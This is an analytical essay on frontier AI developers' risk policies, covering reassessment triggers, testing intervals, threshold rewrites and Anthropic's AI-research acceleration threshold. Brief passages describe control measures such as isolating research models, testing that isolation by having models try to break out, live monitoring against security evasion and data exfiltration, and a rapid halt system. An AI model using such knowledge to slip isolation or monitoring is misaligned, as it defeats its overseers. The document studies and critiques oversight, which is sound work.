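Under the third version of its policy, Anthropic has begun to assess its models together in a risk report that it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they might cause harm and which protections are active, and then assesses the overall risk. Some reports must also go to outside reviewers, though Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require this.

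One argument for assessing models together is that they share protections. OpenAI expects most of its releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones. This saves work and lets the company improve a safeguard everywhere at once. But a way around a shared filter may work on every model behind it, and reviewers who assess each model separately will count that weakness as several small risks.

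Adding up the risks is harder than adding up a bank's losses. Suppose the developer in the numerical example now sells four similar models, and the safeguards on each let through one in 300 of the added attacks. If every attacker chooses one model and gives up when it refuses, the total is still 0.001 attacks a year, however many models are on sale. If attackers who fail with one model try the next, and the safeguards fail independently, the total rises to about 0.004. It would be higher still if the new models attracted people who would not otherwise have attempted an attack. To estimate the total, the developer has to know how attackers move between its products, which testing each model separately cannot show.

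Limits for each model have practical advantages. Staff can test a model before release, and if it is over the threshold, it is clear which model needs more protection. If only the total across products is too high, somebody has to decide which product to restrict, and the head of each product will probably want the restriction to fall on a different one. Periodic reports can also be too slow. Astra went from "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days, less than a third of the shortest interval between Anthropic's reports.

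An assessment of total risk describes the developer's risk profile, but it restrains the developer only if the company has said beforehand what level of risk would make it withdraw a product or cancel a release. Most developers couldn't state that level as a number, but they could commit to updating the assessment before each major launch and explaining what the new product adds to the total risk. The best arrangement is probably to keep thresholds for each model, which are easier to enforce, and to check the total risk whenever the developer adds a product.

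Even a limit on a developer's total risk doesn't cover its competitors. If five companies each allowed 0.001 added attacks a year, together they could allow 0.005, a total none of them had chosen. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. It proposed a series of shared thresholds, each of which developers could cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. To cross the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor their models. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and a developer that pauses alone has a reason to keep the pause short.

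## What counts as a new model and when it must be reassessed

Developers test a model most thoroughly before they release it, but they keep changing it afterwards. They train it further, connect it to tools, improve the software around it and sell it to new customers. No developer can run a full assessment after every change, so each needs rules for which changes require one.

Rules for when a model must be reassessed are hard to write. The developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, tested it for use in a chatbot and put it into a coding agent six months later. Heron's weights haven't changed, so in one sense it isn't a new model. But the developer had called it safe partly because a person would have to carry out every step, and Heron can now run the programs it writes.

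### What prompts a new test

Developers mostly rely on five triggers, and each has a blind spot.

| Trigger | When the developer tests again | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A model took much more computing power to train than the last one tested | Better tools and prompts for an old model |
| Time | A set number of months has passed | Fast progress between two dates |
| Tools and further training | An update could add important abilities | Many small updates |
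| Access | New groups of people can use the model | Heavier use by people who already had it |
| Serious incident | The model causes harm or nearly does | Any danger that has not yet caused an incident |

Nine of the 12 policies that METR compared in December 2025 specified when or how often the developer would test. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold. Microsoft ran quick tests at least every six months to pick up gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Amazon promised to retest a released model before any major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities.

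Google assessed each new frontier model before its first release to outsiders. It assessed later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, which it checked with automated benchmarks. It no longer had to do this once it retired the model or released a more capable one. This limit saves work on models that few people still use, but a developer may keep selling an older model because it is cheaper. If Heron's developer had released Heron 2 in the chatbot and then put the original Heron into the coding agent, a rule like Google's would not by itself have required a new assessment.

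OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a broader rule, which covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold and whose risks the existing safeguards report doesn't address. OpenAI's examples include major new agents, even those that only its staff use, significant new features for an existing model, and small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. The company can't know that a gain is unexpectedly large until it has measured it, so to apply this rule it has to run at least a quick test on updates it expects to be minor.

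Heron's move into a coding agent would not trigger a compute-based reassessment, because the developer did no further training. A six-month testing schedule would cover the change, but only because of when the agent launched. If it had launched two months after the last test, the next test would have been four months away. Amazon's and Google's rules depend on somebody deciding that a new product has made the model more capable. OpenAI's rule on new features fits this case best.

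A developer also has to decide which earlier model to compare the new one with. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the last model the company had fully assessed, and called for a new full assessment if **effective compute** had grown fourfold since then. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power, so doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the method increases it fourfold.

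Suppose a developer fully assesses a model, then releases four updates in a row, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The fourth has about five times the effective compute of the assessed model, so it needs a full assessment under Anthropic's rule, which sets the threshold at a fourfold increase over the last fully assessed model. Comparing each update only with its predecessor would miss this increase. The moving baseline for uplift creates the same problem, and the same solution works.

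Effective compute did not capture how much a model gained from fine-tuning, better prompts and supporting software. Anthropic had no way to measure these gains, so it used a time limit instead. After six months of such improvements, it would run a full assessment even if effective compute had hardly grown. It aimed to finish within about a month of reaching either the compute trigger or the six-month trigger. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could require the next assessment before effective compute had grown fourfold.

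### Anthropic's missed deadline

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under that policy and disclosed that it had completed its latest tests three days late. It then extended the interval to six months.

Anthropic's better argument for allowing three extra months between tests was about quality, since a three-day delay hardly justifies the change. The company said its staff had used the extra days to draw out more of the model's capabilities, and that the three-month schedule had led them to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

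A rushed test can be worse than a late one, because it may lead the developer to clear a dangerous model. But all the evidence for this explanation comes from Anthropic, and a longer interval doesn't ensure that staff use the time well. Anthropic could also have scheduled quick tests every three months and thorough ones every six. In its 2025 policy, it promised to run quick tests "routinely", without setting dates.

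Anthropic had also fallen short on its safety margin. The 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, which meant that a model should be far enough below a threshold that six times the effective compute would not bring it there. If a developer with this buffer tests again after a fourfold increase, effective compute can still grow by half before the model reaches the threshold. That leaves some time to finish the tests and prepare safeguards.

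But to set the buffer, a developer has to predict what a model it has not yet trained will be able to do. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area for this, and it said its methods could not support confident predictions. It relied on rough predictions instead, and its new policy replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly as models grew, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later. The old figure gave little protection if nobody could tell whether a model met it, but removing it gives the company more freedom to decide when a model is too close to a threshold.

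The review also raised the question of whether a developer can change its tests without changing the threshold. Anthropic had replaced the provisional tasks it used to test a model's autonomy, and its policy was unclear about whether this required an amendment first. Anthropic was still testing whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and believed the new tasks measured this better. The change was therefore a reassessment rather than a reset, provided that the new tasks are no harder for a model of the same ability. A new measure can loosen an unchanged limit, as JPMorgan's new VaR model did, so a developer that replaces its tests should run the old and new ones on the same model at least once and publish both results.

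### How much can change in six months

Whether six months is too long depends on how fast models improve. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, its growth between two tests is:

growth = 2^(interval / doubling time)

The best-known doubling times come from METR's work on **task horizons**. A model's task horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months.

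| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 3 months | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.0x |
| 6 months | 1.8x | 2.8x | 4.1x |
| 12 months | 3.3x | 8.0x | 17x |

At the slowest of these rates, task horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 in six months. At the fastest rate, a developer would have to test about every 11 weeks to allow no more growth than that between tests. A fixed testing interval can therefore become too long if growth speeds up, much as a bank's fixed risk appetite can become too large when its capacity falls.

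Task horizons measure the length of work a model can do, not how dangerous it is. A model might learn to complete programming projects four times as long without getting any better at helping a novice grow a pathogen. Crucial advice to that novice might take another model only a few seconds to give, with no change in its task horizon. The fourfold growth in the table also differs from the fourfold increase in effective compute after which Anthropic required a new assessment, because quadrupling compute may not quadruple the task horizon.

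The formula is still useful for checking how much an interval depends on the assumed rate of progress. Suppose a model would cross the cyberattack threshold once it could complete a break-in that takes an expert 40 hours, and it passes today's test because it can manage only 12. By the next test, six months later, it could manage about 22 hours at the slowest rate, 34 at the middle rate and 50 at the fastest. It would cross the threshold before that test only at the fastest rate, but the developer can't be sure in advance which rate will apply.

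A developer can deal with this uncertainty by testing more often, keeping a wider safety margin or adding a trigger that responds to progress itself. The last is the most efficient if the developer can measure progress well. If it can't, a fixed date is still valuable because staff don't have to notice a change before they test, and outsiders can easily check whether they were late. Outsiders could tell if Anthropic missed a three-month deadline by three days, but they couldn't measure a delay that precisely if testing depended on staff noticing a "material" change.

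### Anthropic's current schedule

Anthropic no longer uses the fourfold trigger. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. It also covers models that only staff use if they could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either by sabotaging important work or by automating research. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

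Anthropic publishes a safety document called a system card with each new model, but it doesn't publish a risk report each time. Suppose one risk report covers the models available on 1 January and comes out on 31 January, and the next comes out on 31 July. A model released on 2 January might not appear in a risk report for almost seven months.

Anthropic must also publish risk analyses outside its regular schedule in two cases. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new one. If it determines that a model used only by staff could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

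Thirty days is short even at the fastest rate of progress in the table. But the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes that determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. Staff may have been using the model for some time by then. Both rules also depend on the company's view of what is "significantly" more capable or more dangerous. The fourfold trigger was hard to measure but left the company less room for judgement.

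A developer can compare new models with a fixed baseline without using a number. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It did so because it could no longer confidently rule out, without more subjective judgement than it liked, that its models had reached a threshold for automating research. It concluded that the next model, Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but published a sabotage report for it in February 2026 anyway. Small improvements that add up to a clear one still trigger a report, because Anthropic compares each new model with Opus 4.5 rather than with the previous model, though people may disagree about what "clearly" means.

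### OpenAI's six-monthly decision

OpenAI sets out its schedule in its Frontier Governance Framework. Every six months, it decides whether to update the model report for each of its most capable models. This report records the model's risks and what the company has done about them. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
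- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice.

The first exemption uses a sensible baseline, since small changes add up until OpenAI next updates the report. But it considers only the model's capabilities. If OpenAI had put an unchanged Heron into a coding agent, it might conclude that those capabilities were the same. It would then have to rely on its separate promise to reassess a model when the way people use it materially increases the risk. That promise applies at any time, but only to models covered by the EU's AI Act.

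The second exemption saves OpenAI from updating a report on a model that it is about to surpass. But release plans change, and OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If a company skips an update because a new model is due in three weeks and then delays that model, the old report may go without an update for much longer than a month. The framework does not cover this case. OpenAI could address it by making the exemption expire if the new model has not appeared within the month.

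OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests between these decisions to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. The EU code, as quoted by METR, is firmer. Developers that sign it promise to run lighter tests at suitable points, which they may define by time, computing power, stage of development, user access or what the model can do in its surroundings. If the results are worrying, they must look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

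OpenAI also assesses the framework itself at least every 12 months. It considers changes in the law, in the capabilities of leading models and in the available safeguards, as well as incidents elsewhere in the industry. It also checks whether it is using the right factors to decide when to update the framework. If it finds that it has not followed the EU code, it must draw up a plan to correct this.

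A yearly assessment is reasonable for a document about procedures, but models can change a lot in a year. If task horizons doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold between assessments. OpenAI therefore needs to act on important changes as they happen and use the yearly assessment as a final check.

### What the law treats as a new model

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treated a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's life, which begins at the start of its main training run. A developer can therefore release an improved version without legally creating a new model. This spares companies from starting again after every small update, but the law can't rely on new models alone to trigger reassessment.

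Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer must carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. This applies even if the model's name and weights have not changed. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

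The code requires less of a developer when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already dealt with. Siméon Campos, a specialist in AI risk management, gave an example in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Suppose Anthropic trains its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together and plans to release all three. If it can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it will have little left to do specifically for Sonnet and Haiku.

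A developer whose model qualifies is exempt from publishing summaries of its framework and model report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, says that the developer may also skip the independent outside tests that the code normally requires, and that qualifying depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks.

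The reasoning is sound for a small model that can do less than the larger one, is used in the same products and has the same safeguards. But a small model is usually cheaper and faster, so a developer may use it where the large one would cost too much. Suppose Heron has a smaller version, Wren, that scores slightly lower on every benchmark. If the developer tested Heron only in a chatbot and plans to let Wren run programs on customers' computers, Wren could be more dangerous in practice, which a comparison of benchmark scores would not reveal.

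Small differences can also accumulate unnoticed if a developer compares each new model only with the previous one. The developer should instead compare each new model with one it has assessed in full, as Anthropic did with its fourfold trigger.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The clause does not define how much modification is substantial. Further training that taught Heron new ways to break into networks would presumably qualify. Putting the same weights into a coding agent might not, because the developer would have changed the product but not the model.

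Under a separate rule for models used internally, SB 53 requires the developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office. For long internal projects, in which staff may use a powerful model for months before the company releases anything, this rule works better than the one on modified models. But the law requires summaries only of assessments that the developer has made, so the rule's value depends on how often the developer makes them.

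### OpenAI's three reviews of the same model

A developer can avoid some of these problems by linking its reviews to what a model is allowed to reach. In November 2026, OpenAI described three stages for a model: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. The model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, even if its weights have not changed.

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet know whether it can rely on a model's alignment, so it trains its most capable models without live internet access and keeps them in isolated computer systems. It also tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they are supposed to be cut off from. If they succeed, the isolation is too weak for those models.

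Employees then start using the model for practical work. IT之家 reported that staff can give it access to more of the internet, Slack messages, code and the company's own infrastructure. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring, particularly to stop it from getting around security restrictions or sending private data to unauthorised places. After release, many more people can use the model, and OpenAI has less control over what they ask it to do.

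The main weakness that the Hugging Face break-in exposed was that OpenAI's strictest requirements took effect too late, and these reviews address it. They also account for how a model's risks can vary with where it runs. A model that tries to send data to an outside server may fail harmlessly in an isolated system but cause a serious leak on an employee's computer.

The reviews can still miss failures that nobody has thought to test for. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described such a case. A small number of staff using a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. The model would probably have passed the old tests again. After a serious incident, a developer should therefore ask why its tests missed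 the problem before it runs them again.

This case also suggests that limited internal use is itself a valuable test, provided that the company watches the model closely and can stop it quickly. According to IT之家, OpenAI has built a system that can halt further output from research work within 35 seconds of a stop command. OpenAI allows an hour for raising the most serious alerts and checking whether they are false alarms, so most of the delay would come from deciding whether to give the command.

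Reviews between stages don't cover changes within a stage. Heron's chatbot and its coding agent are both products for outsiders, so this system alone would not require a new review for moving from one to the other. The developer would also need a rule for new features, such as the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, though that rule may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the document.

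## When a threshold itself should be rewritten

When a reassessment shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer should apply the safeguards it promised and keep the threshold's definition unchanged. Developers set thresholds in advance so that they don't have to decide how much danger is too much when a finished model is ready for release.

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model that its developer put into a coding agent, now breaks into all three practice networks without a hint. Some staff give three reasons not to treat this as crossing the cyberattack threshold, but none shows that the developer drew the line in the wrong place. The first is that real networks are harder to attack than practice ones, which is a reason to build a better test. The second is that a rival already sells something just as capable, which matters when the developer works out how much a release would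 add to the existing risk. The third is that the safeguards will drive customers away, which matters to the developer's profits.

Anyone arguing for a reset has to show that the threshold itself is flawed. Any of four flaws is serious enough: no available test can show whether a model has crossed the threshold, the threshold tracks the wrong threat, nobody has defined the next level up, or a model well below the threshold could cause serious harm.

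### When no test can settle the question

A threshold can be sound even when the test for it is bad. If every new model passes a quiz, the developer needs a harder quiz or a laboratory trial. The threshold's definition is at fault only if well-informed people would still disagree about whether a model had crossed it after seeing the best evidence anyone could realistically collect.

Anthropic came close to this in March 2025, when it split its threshold for AI that does AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. If a model reached the lower level, the company had to write an affirmative case identifying the most pressing ways a model with misaligned goals could do damage and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

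Anthropic had growing doubts about whether its models were still below the lower level, and publishing a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was a sensible way to handle them. The report covered similar material to the affirmative case, so it mattered less whether the model had crossed the threshold. But a report is a small burden, and Anthropic might have been slower to volunteer a safeguard that delayed the release.

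Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The third version has no threshold for entry-level research. A new sabotage threshold partly replaces it, and applies once people rely heavily on an AI system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. This threshold depends partly on how the system is used. That part is easier to assess than the old threshold, because a developer knows what access it has given a model much better than it knows whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

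Elsewhere the new version is harder to apply. Anthropic said it could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, so it now calls on developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It admitted that developers might differ greatly on what makes a good assessment. A developer that drops a threshold because it can't test for it should replace it with one it can test for.

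The timing of such resets is another reason to be suspicious of them. Test results become less clear as models approach the threshold, so a developer will tend to discover that its threshold is untestable just as the safeguards are about to be required. The remedy is to treat the model as over the old threshold until a better one is in force, so that the developer doesn't benefit from its own uncertainty.

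### When the threshold tracks the wrong threat

Developers base a threshold on a capability because they think that capability leads to a particular harm. If the harm turns out to depend on a different ability, or on different people, the threshold may be easy to test but of little use.

Anthropic has had three versions of its threshold for the most dangerous biological and chemical weapons in 14 months. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. By February 2026, the threshold covered significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, given to "threat actors" such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts. The company revised this wording in May, saying the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". It also published a copy of the policy with the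 changes marked.

The February wording had at least one gap that would justify a change. The lower threshold covered people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who wanted to make weapons of a known kind. The upper threshold covered more capable groups, but only if the harm could go far beyond COVID-19. Suppose a model's advice is too technical for a science graduate but lets a team of trained virologists make a pathogen about as deadly as COVID-19. Neither threshold, read literally, covers that model, although it could help kill millions of people.

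A developer that claims its threshold tracks the wrong threat should be able to describe a model that the old wording misclassifies. It should then apply both wordings to the models it has already assessed and report which classifications change. If the new wording covers dangerous models that the old one missed, the developer is restricting itself, and outsiders have little reason to doubt its motives. If the new wording excludes models that the old one covered, the developer needs evidence that those models don't pose the threat the threshold is meant to track.

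Better wording doesn't establish which test result would count as crossing a threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, described an exercise in which scientists used the model to work on two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below its upper biological threshold.

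In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi agreed with that decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. The question is fair because the time saved had nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, and a developer that hasn't said which measure is decisive can always cite the more reassuring one.

### Defining the next level in time

A threshold can also become less useful once all of a developer's leading models have crossed it. If they all now need AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's stricter set of safeguards, the threshold that triggered those safeguards no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. The developer next has to decide when to go beyond those safeguards, and it may not have written a threshold for that.

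In March 2025, Anthropic promised to re-examine its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards. In the same update, it clarified which abilities would require more than AI Safety Level 3. It was right to do this before putting Level 3 into effect for any model. OpenAI, by contrast, still had no standard for Critical safeguards when Astra reached the Critical level.

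If the next level is undefined, a developer has reason to add a threshold but not to move the existing one, which still has to trigger the lower set of safeguards for every new model. Raising the old threshold to serve as the next level would leave the models in between without those safeguards.

An upgrade is a good time to check the thresholds, because it shows that models have become more capable. It works less well as a deadline, because one model may pass two levels at once, and the developer would then need the upper definition before making the lower upgrade. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic also moved away from numbered safety levels and now asks for arguments that fit each threshold. With fewer distinct upgrades, the company has fewer obvious occasions for the re-examination it promised in 2025.

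### Serious harm below the threshold

Google DeepMind widened its framework in 2025, when the third version added a critical level for harmful manipulation. But its critical levels cover only severe harm, so a model could do considerable damage and still fall below all of them. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier for less extreme risks.

A hypothetical example shows why a developer might want this tier. One model is below the critical threshold for cyberattack but helps criminals carry out 200 extra attacks a year on small firms, each costing $500,000. Another is above the threshold and enables one extra attack on a power grid every ten years, costing $1 billion. Both add an average of $100 million of damage a year. The model that threatens the grid needs stricter safeguards, because a society recovers from many small losses more easily than from one huge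 one, but the model below the threshold clearly needs some too.

A lower tier lets a developer match lighter safeguards to a lesser danger. If Google had instead lowered its critical thresholds, its strictest measures would have applied to many more models, and safeguards designed to protect power grids would have hindered many ordinary programmers for a modest benefit. The lower tier also has a different purpose from Google's alert thresholds, which warn that a model is approaching a critical level. A model might reach a tracked level and cause harm there without ever coming near the critical one.

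A developer needs less evidence to add a lower tier than to make other resets, provided that it leaves the upper threshold unchanged. If it also raises the upper threshold, a model that would have needed strict safeguards may now need only light ones, even though the policy looks more detailed.

### How Anthropic redefined its AI research threshold

All four of these problems appear in the history of Anthropic's AI research threshold. The table gives its main versions in simplified form.

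| Date | How a model or the company could reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A model can fully automate entry-level AI research (lower level) or dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute (higher level) |
| February 2026 | A model can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams; in practice, it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one |
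| April 2026 | The same, but Anthropic clarifies that AI must double the rate of progress in capabilities, not the productivity of researchers |
| By November 2026 | A model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase |

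Anthropic worries about automated research mainly because of speed. If AI makes AI research much faster, every other dangerous ability may arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. The entry-level threshold was a poor measure of this speedup. A model might do all of a junior researcher's work but hardly speed up progress if a shortage of computers was the main constraint. Another might greatly speed up senior researchers but be unable to run a small project alone. This was a good reason to change what the threshold measured, even aside from the difficulty of testing it.

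Anthropic lost its early warning when it removed the entry-level threshold, which had required some safeguards before research accelerated dramatically. In the version that removed it, Anthropic noted that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which would be similar to the one it had removed.

Anthropic said the April clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the two readings differ greatly. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, with staff working for six months and waiting another six while computers train and test it. If AI doubles the staff's productivity, their part takes three months and the project takes nine, so progress is only a third faster. Even if AI made them 12 times as productive, the project would take six and a half months, and progress would be about 1.85 times as fast.

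The split between working and waiting is invented, but METR later found a similar contrast at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. People tend to judge their own productivity badly, so the staff's estimate may be far too high. But if Anthropic had read the threshold in terms of productivity, that estimate would have put the company well past it.

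The baseline also changed. In February, Anthropic compared progress with that of 2018 to 2024. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that by November the company was comparing it with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it had seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

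Using the fastest rate of progress without AI's help as the baseline can make the threshold considerably harder to reach. Suppose a capability index rose by 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, then by 12 points a year for reasons unrelated to AI, such as more computing power. It now rises by 20 points a year, which is 2.5 times the 2018–2024 rate but only about 1.7 times the fastest rate without AI's help. The new baseline is well justified because the threat is AI speeding up its own development, not faster progress from a larger budget. But the result now depends on why progress sped up in the past, which is harder to establish than how fast it was.

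### Expecting to cross a threshold

Under the November wording, Anthropic can reach the threshold before anyone has measured a doubling, because the company need only "observe or expect" one. Counting an expected doubling makes sense for a threshold on pace, since benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research behind them has been done.

In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the company's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing. It also thought the overall argument did not account for how much research could accelerate before AI fully automated it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted how heavily the report relied on evidence that outsiders could not see, including internal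 tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

The company's position changed quickly in the autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the company's filing for the sale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared between the second and third versions.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
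|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI research has accelerated by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Original filing | Anthropic may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | The models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed it |
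| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | Mythos 5.2 has not met it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it, on the basis of what it expects |

The private version of the August report expressed less confidence than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it seemed plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

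At that rate, a developer makes as much progress in a year as it would otherwise make in two years less 11 days. No measurement of AI progress is nearly precise enough to detect an 11-day difference. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately described Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

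Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models were still below the threshold, and METR did not conclude that Anthropic had missed a clear crossing. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low. However, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* records that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought, from her reading of her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

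Her colleagues had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff for a second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used Anthropic's own capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and included unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI easily accounts for a "substantial part" of the acceleration, and the main uncertainty is whether the total acceleration has reached a factor of two.

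The Mythos 5.2 card gave a similar estimate of 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times and got a factor of two or more in 32 of the refits. thezvi argued that the company therefore could not rule out a doubling and should have treated the threshold as met. He would be right under the precaution that OpenAI applied to Astra. But Anthropic's policy is based on what the company observes or expects, and a factor that is probably below two is not an observed doubling. Still, a chance of about one in three is high for a threshold meant to give early warning, and a doubling was already described as plausible in the private August report.

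The card and the filing, which appeared a day apart, seem to contradict each other because they differ in scope. The card covers one model, while the filing covers Anthropic's overall progress and its unfinished models. The company said explicitly that it based its determination on expectations, not on what it had observed in its current models.

The clause worked on this point, because waiting for an observed doubling would have meant acting later. The clause was probably already relevant on 2 November. If expecting to meet a threshold is enough to meet it, a company that says it "may imminently meet" the threshold is very close to saying it has met it.

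The clause still lacks a time limit. Many AI researchers expect AI to double the pace of research eventually, and without a time limit, any developer that shares this view has already crossed the threshold. In the filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. If the clause counted only a doubling expected within, say, six months, staff would have a definite question to answer, and outsiders could later check whether the forecast had been right.

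For now they can check very little. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and the material METR could not discuss included forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because a report that speeds up the whole industry would worsen the danger it describes. But it applies much less to the size and date of the acceleration Anthropic expects, since disclosing them would reveal little about how to achieve it.

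Anthropic's filing is probably more careful than a blog post would be, because companies have strong legal reasons to tell investors about serious risks. But Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on the same day, Anthropic set a price range for a share sale of up to $64.4 billion. Research that moves twice as fast is a danger to the public but may also attract investors, so Anthropic was not simply admitting something against its own interest. METR's similar figure is better evidence that the acceleration is real, because METR takes no payment for its work, though it depended on Anthropic for the data.

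Anthropic does not appear to have rewritten the threshold after meeting it. On 12 November, Zinner found nothing on the company's policy page dated after the August risk report, which suggests it had not published a new version of the policy since. He also found no separate announcement of the determination on that page or in Anthropic's newsroom.

The company therefore owes the measures it planned for this threshold. It had said it would:

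- complete ambitious research projects on security;
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including from its own models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically;
- find more ways around its own safeguards than the outside testers it pays to look for them;
- report on all of this, subject to outside review.

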